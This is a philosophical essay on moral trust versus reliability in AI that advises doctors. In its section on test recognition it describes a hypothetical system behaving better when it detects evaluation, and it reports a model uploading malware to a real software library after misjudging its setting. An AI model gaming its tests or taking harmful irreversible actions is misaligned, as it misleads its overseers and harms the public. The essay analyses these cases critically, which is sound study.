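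In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) define someone as trustworthy to the extent that she has a strong disposition to meet her obligations. The definition does not mention motives. A babysitter is trustworthy if she can be counted on to watch and feed the children. The context determines which tasks matter and how strong the disposition must be.

They argue that AI systems have obligations too, because anything with a function can work as it should or fail to. A heart that doesn't beat at a normal rate is malfunctioning, although hearts have no will or character. An artefact can have a design function, which comes from what its designer intended, and an etiological function, which comes from a history of success that helps explain why things of its kind still exist. Knives, for example, still exist partly because earlier knives cut things and people benefited.

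When the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detection system designed to crash whenever it encounters a simple, common tumour. The system does what its designer planned, but cancer-detection systems exist because they find tumours, so this one fails to meet its obligations and is less trustworthy than a normal system.

The philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trustworthiness also doesn't require good motives. She held that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. If a system's commitments come from its design, the crashing system fulfils all of them, so her account would wrongly count it as trustworthy. A self-driving car that refused every destination would also have no unfulfilled commitments, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

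Simion and Kelp's account is weaker when a system survives for bad reasons. Suppose a benefits office keeps a fraud-scoring model because it recovers money cheaply, even though it often accuses innocent families. If recovering money explains the model's survival, then on their account the model is functioning properly. Simion and Kelp could reply that the relevant kind is "benefits software", which exists to get money to people who are entitled to it. But then the moral verdict depends on which kind we choose. A new kind of system also has no history, so only its design could give it obligations, and the problem of the crashing detector returns.

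It is also unclear whether this is moral trust. A heart has a function, but nobody can blame it for failing. Dorsch and Deroy could accept everything Simion and Kelp say about functions and still call a good system only "reliable at what it is for", meaning that it meets the standard its function sets. Simion and Kelp do show that a claim of reliability is incomplete until someone specifies the task, and that the designer is not the only authority on what the task is.

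### Reliable at what, and for whom

In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) think the philosophical debate about trust has reached a stalemate. Philosophers disagree about both what trust means and which relationships count as trust, so they cannot settle the debate by testing definitions against examples. Zanotti and colleagues instead ask what the notion of trustworthy AI is supposed to do.

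Their answer comes from the EU's 2019 guidelines, in which accuracy falls under only one of seven requirements. The others include privacy, fairness and human oversight. Zanotti and colleagues use systems that detect skin cancer to show why accuracy is not enough. These systems have matched or outperformed doctors in tests, but some have done significantly worse on dark skin. Developers also make choices that accuracy figures don't measure, such as whether the software recognises only two genders, or how much accuracy to give up for a model that people can understand.

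Zanotti and colleagues therefore propose a separate notion of trust for AI. Like trust between people, it requires something ethical in addition to reliability, and it offers some guarantee to a person who is vulnerable. In their example, someone climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague holds it. She can't be certain that he will hold on, but he has a moral obligation not to deliberately let her fall. With AI, features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy take the place of his obligation.

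In the ladder example, the colleague's obligation is reassuring because he can recognise it and act on it, whereas a fairness requirement is reassuring only if someone has checked that the system meets it in practice, which is a further question about reliability. The defect in the skin cancer systems, for instance, shows up when error rates are measured separately for light and dark skin. Privacy and oversight are harder to express as error rates, but they depend mostly on what the hospital and the developer do. Zanotti and colleagues are right that overall accuracy leaves out a great deal, but that doesn't show that what it leaves out is a moral quality of the system.

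In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind (2024) argue that a user's trust is justified only if both the assistant and its developer are competent and "aligned", meaning that they serve the user's values and interests. They consider assistants that plan and carry out tasks for a user, including giving medical advice.

| | Competence | Alignment |
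|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It can do what it is supposed to do | It serves the user's values and interests |
| Developer | It has the skill to build a capable assistant | It has the skill, motives and commitments to build an assistant that serves the user |

Manzini and colleagues give the example of an assistant that seems to book holidays to suit the user, but favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access. In medicine, an error rate might not reveal this kind of favouritism. Suppose two drugs work equally well, but an assistant always recommends the more expensive one because its maker pays the developer. Every recommendation is medically correct, so the error rate is zero, but patients pay more than they need to.

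A hospital that suspected this could count how often the assistant recommended each drug. So alignment can also be measured, once someone suspects a problem. In this example, the developer is at fault. Manzini and colleagues accept that an AI system cannot truly betray anyone, because it lacks the motives and commitments of a full moral agent. They expect moral trustworthiness mainly from the people who build the assistant.

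It also needs an addition to fit decision support. With a personal assistant, the user is usually the person whose interests are at stake. When an insurer uses AI to review claims, the insurer is the user, but patients bear the consequences. A system could be perfectly aligned with the insurer and still refuse care that patients need.

### Tasks with no track record

Dorsch and Deroy argue that moral trustworthiness is useful mainly when someone has no track record, as when an untrained partner offers to cut your hair. They restrict their argument to systems trained on cases with known right answers, but doctors can now ask a general-purpose language model about almost anything. Suppose a doctor asks one how to treat a patient who has two rare diseases and refuses blood transfusions. The model may have excellent scores on medical exams, but nobody has counted its errors on cases like this.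 There is also no known right answer to how much risk to accept for the sake of the patient's beliefs. By Dorsch and Deroy's own reasoning, the model's character should matter in such a case.

The rule that nobody should use AI for a task without the required training is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. People value these models because they can attempt unfamiliar tasks, and a developer cannot predict which conversations will involve high stakes.

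Dorsch and Deroy could give a better reply based on their note to the haircut example, which says that the partner is unreliable at cutting hair but reliable at following moral norms. If the partner's moral reliability justifies the haircut, a model might be reliable in a similar way without having a conscience. It would have to behave as a conscientious adviser would across many tasks, for example by saying when it is guessing, asking for missing facts and pointing out risks the doctor has not mentioned. Evaluators can count how often it does these things even when nobody knows the best treatment.

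This keeps reliability as the standard, but it concedes something to the critics, because the evaluators would be measuring candour and caution, which people ordinarily regard as parts of character. But good conduct would not guarantee good advice. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out that a system can be ethically aligned yet unreliable. A candid model might usefully tell the doctor that it doesn't know how to treat her patient, but she would still need a treatment.

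### What developers now aim for

Some developers have begun to train models for character, partly because models face unfamiliar tasks. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", like a person who has good values and is also extremely good at their job.

Anthropic previously trained Claude to follow a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. It now tries to teach the model the reasons for acting in certain ways. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles if they are to show good judgement in novel situations. This change resembles the distinction Dorsch and Deroy draw between following a rule and being guided by a norm. But a model trained on explanations of norms might learn only to produce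 such explanations, so the training method does not show whether Claude is guided by norms.

Microsoft published a "humanist AI code of conduct" in September 2026. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), the code rejects the ideas of AI welfare and legal personhood, whereas Anthropic describes itself as deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status. Both companies tell their models not to deceive users or help with crimes. Developers can evidently try to make a system behave morally without agreeing on whether it could be a moral agent.

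Neither document is evidence that the training worked. Neerav Kingsland, of Anthropic's internal think tank, told a Harvard audience that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution 100% of the time. Yemeni soldiers got Claude to help design missile-guidance software before Anthropic banned the accounts. A hospital therefore can't infer from the constitution how Claude will treat its patients, but it can use the document to hold Anthropic to account, because the company has said publicly what conduct to expect.

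### Moral competence and its outward signs

A morally competent system would recognise which facts matter morally and respond to them. The outward signs of this competence, such as considerate language and conventional answers, are much easier to produce. A model could learn to add "it is important to respect the patient's wishes" to every answer without those wishes affecting its advice.

One way to separate the two is to change a single fact and see whether the advice changes when it should. If a patient refuses an operation, her surname should not affect the advice, but it should matter if she was delirious with fever when she refused, and the model should be able to identify that as the reason. IatroBench, a medical test, similarly changed only whether a patient or a doctor was asking. Models gave doctors fuller guidance, which counts somewhat against the models' moral competence, although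 an adviser might have a legitimate reason to tell a doctor more, since a doctor can supervise a risky change of dose.

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues suggest what developers would need to add. They argue that wisdom depends on metacognition, by which they mean strategies for managing one's own problem-solving, such as intellectual humility, considering other people's perspectives and adapting to the context. Dorsch and Deroy also want systems to monitor their own performance, but they think this can replace moral qualities, whereas Johnson and colleagues see metacognition as part of what would make a machine wise. *Imagining and building wise machines* is an opinion article about what to build, so it does not establish that current models have these abilities.

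Users' impressions are poor evidence of moral competence. In their review, Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which is the belief that a system is ethical and sincere. People can have moral trust in a system whether or not it is a moral agent. The review cites research in which an AI's moral advice persuaded people even when the AI gave no good reasons. In another study, people in several countries said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but advice from either changed their judgements about equally. What people say about a system's morals may therefore not even predict whether they will follow its advice.

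A system that passed difficult tests of this kind on unfamiliar cases would be useful to a doctor even if philosophers still disputed whether it understood anything. Passing would not make it blameworthy, because the tests would show that it responds to the moral reasons in the evaluators' cases, while blame also requires being able to answer for one's response.

### When a system can recognise a test

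All of this testing assumes that a system behaves in the same way when nobody is testing it. Suppose a system gives bad advice in 1% of the cases it identifies as tests and 10% of all others. If it identifies 90% of tests correctly, evaluators will measure an error rate of about 2%:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

Testing a million cases instead of a thousand would make this figure more precise, but no closer to 10%. The system's record is like that of a sexist employer who treats his staff well only while the law can punish him. To predict what either will do when nobody is checking, we need to know something like a motive.

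The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. A model can also do damage by mistaking a real situation for a test. Harvard Gazette describes a case, which Anthropic reported in the summer of 2026, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was dealing only with a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library to complete a task. The malware was taken down within an hour.

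Good values alone might not have prevented this, because the model was wrong about whether the situation was real. A pilot who cares about her passengers may willingly crash a flight simulator. But a conscientious agent who had any doubt would have checked before doing something so harmful. Caring about people includes checking the facts that affect them, so it is hard to say whether the model lacked competence or care here.

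Someone who favours reliability can reply that evaluators should look for better records. A hospital can compare a system's advice in ordinary use with what later happened to the patients, and it can mix disguised test cases into the normal workload. Neither method requires a theory of the system's motives. But patients suffer the consequences of any errors the hospital discovers in ordinary use, and the records may contain no sign of a one-in-a-million disaster before it happens.

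Knowing a system's motives would help most with those rare disasters, but much of the evidence about its motives also comes from what it says and does. A system that gives better advice when it detects a test may also seem kinder and more honest during the test. The objection shows that a track record can be weak evidence, but moral trust based on the same observations would be no better supported.

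### Two advisers with the same error rate

Imagine two advisers who recommend drug doses. Each has been wrong in 50 of 1,000 past cases, but only one of them cares about the patient.

Two advisers with the same error rate can cause different amounts of harm. If the careful adviser made 5 dangerous errors and the indifferent one made 20, every patient would have a reason to prefer the careful one. But patients would only need to know how serious each adviser's errors are, not what its attitude is, and communicating reliability properly includes telling them that.

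Now suppose the two advisers' past errors were equally harmful, and they behave differently only in unusual situations that did not arise in those 1,000 cases. For example, a clerk might enter a patient's weight in pounds when the form asks for kilograms. The careful adviser questions the implausible weight nine times in ten, and the indifferent adviser only once in ten. If a hospital later has 100 such cases, the careful adviser will miss about 10 and the indifferent one about 90.

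Dorsch and Deroy could say that the careful adviser was more reliable all along, because they define reliability partly by success in relevant situations that have not occurred. That is true, but the hospital could not have learned it from the record. If the hospital had known which adviser cared, it would have had a good reason to choose her before the first mistaken weight.

A hospital could learn whether a human adviser cares about patients from her colleagues or from how she treats patients. Software that sounds caring is much weaker evidence, because developers can easily train a model to sound that way. The hospital would do better to enter some wrong patient weights and count how many the system flags. The system's record then includes how well it catches such errors, and its supposed attitude adds nothing to predictions about similar cases, though there will always be situations nobody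 thought to test.

Finally, suppose the two advisers would perform equally well in every possible situation and be equally open about their mistakes. The doctor would then have no reason to expect better advice from the careful one. A patient might still object to an indifferent human adviser, because a person who could care about her and doesn't is failing to respect her. She has less reason to object to indifferent software, because software that can't care about anyone isn't withholding care from her. Her doctor can still give her the attention she wants. If a future system could care about patients and did not, its indifference might wrong them too.

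### Trust as a relationship with communities

The story of the two advisers leaves out who decided what would count as an error. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, argue that trust is a moral relationship that people build over time, and that nobody can design it into a product or certify it with a checklist. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become who they are through their relationships with others. They propose four principles:

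- Communitarianism: developers involve the affected community throughout a system's life and give weight to the common good.
- Respect for others: they protect each person's dignity and seek the community's consent as well as the individual's.
- Integrity: they do what is right even when the law does not require it.
- Design publicity: they explain why they built the system as they did and what values it contains.

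Amugongo and colleagues apply these principles to a system that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers would meet to agree on its goals before anyone built it. Communities would help decide which data it used, and patients could control how others reused their records. Clinicians and patient representatives would help choose the criteria for evaluating it. Once the system was in use, a committee representing all these groups would periodically review its performance, and the developer could restore an earlier version if an update made the advice worse.

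Prescribing antibiotics more readily, for example, may help today's patient but make infections harder to treat in future. Someone must decide how many needless prescriptions are acceptable to avoid leaving one serious infection untreated. An error rate can't settle this, and the people who will live with the consequences have a strong claim to take part in the decision.

The proposal leaves open who speaks for a community and what happens when its members disagree. A patient with a dangerous infection might reasonably refuse to let a committee's concern about antibiotic resistance decide her treatment. Amugongo and colleagues want to protect both individual dignity and the common good, but they don't offer a clear rule for when the two conflict. Their antibiotic system is only an illustration, so it can't show whether this process would produce better advice or more trust.

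Amugongo and colleagues think regulations should require developers to work with affected communities. They also regard mistrust as a legitimate response from people whom institutions have watched, excluded or discriminated against, not as a failure to correct with better publicity. Anthropic's constitution falls well short of their standard for participation. The company consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who noted that the document does not derive its authority from the people it affects.

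Amugongo and colleagues warn that designing systems to be trustworthy can move trust from people to artefacts and obscure who is morally responsible. They prefer to speak of trust in relationships that AI mediates, although they sometimes describe the system itself as a partner. On the clearer version of their view, the community would trust the developers and clinicians who keep their promises to it, so they are not really arguing for trust in the machine.

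### Whether moral trust weakens human accountability

Everett and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for shifting responsibility from people to a system. They cite experiments suggesting that people feel less responsible for their decisions when AI helps them, as participants did in a simulated drone strike. In simulated flights, people who received AI recommendations failed to act when they should have, and acted when they should not have, more often than people without them.

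These experiments tested the effect of assistance, not of moral trust. People might feel less responsible with any system they consider accurate. Moral trust could plausibly weaken their sense of responsibility further, because a doctor who believes the system has already weighed the ethics of a treatment may not do so herself. To test this, researchers would have to describe the same system to some participants as accurate and to others as accurate and ethical, then compare how carefully the two groups decide.

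In principle, a responsible machine need not relieve anyone else of responsibility. On List's account, group agents are responsible alongside their members, and a morally competent system could likewise be one more responsible party. But a company can compensate a patient, and a doctor can lose her licence. If a hospital transferred part of its accountability to a machine that could neither pay compensation nor lose a licence, the patient would have no one to hold to account for that part.

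Zanotti and colleagues consider the proposal to keep the word "reliable" for AI and stretch it to include ethical requirements. They argue that this could also remove responsibility from people, because it would make ethics look like a technical problem for engineers to solve in the design. The danger is real, but a certificate of trustworthiness could have the same effect. Whichever word it uses, a hospital can protect its patients by naming the people who must explain and review the system once it is in use.

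Manzini and colleagues suggest a way for the two kinds of trust to support each other. They argue that an assistant deserves trust only if its developer does, so evidence about the assistant alone is never enough. They ask for evidence of safeguards in the assistant's design, good practice within the company, and outside governance. They add that such evidence reduces the need for trust, since a person with firm assurances depends less on anyone's good will.

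Some character-like qualities would make human accountability easier. A system that consistently reported its doubts and mistakes would give the doctor something to act on and an investigator something to examine. Independent judgement is harder to audit. Suppose a hospital's protocol requires starting antibiotics immediately, but the system advises waiting because it judges this to be better for the patient. An auditor could check a fixed rule, but might have only the system's own explanation of its judgement, which may not be accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules are more transparent in advance.

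A hospital could let the system question the protocol but not depart from it on its own authority. The system would explain to the doctor why waiting might be better, and the doctor would decide. The patient would benefit from any moral sensitivity the system had, and could still ask the doctor to justify the decision.
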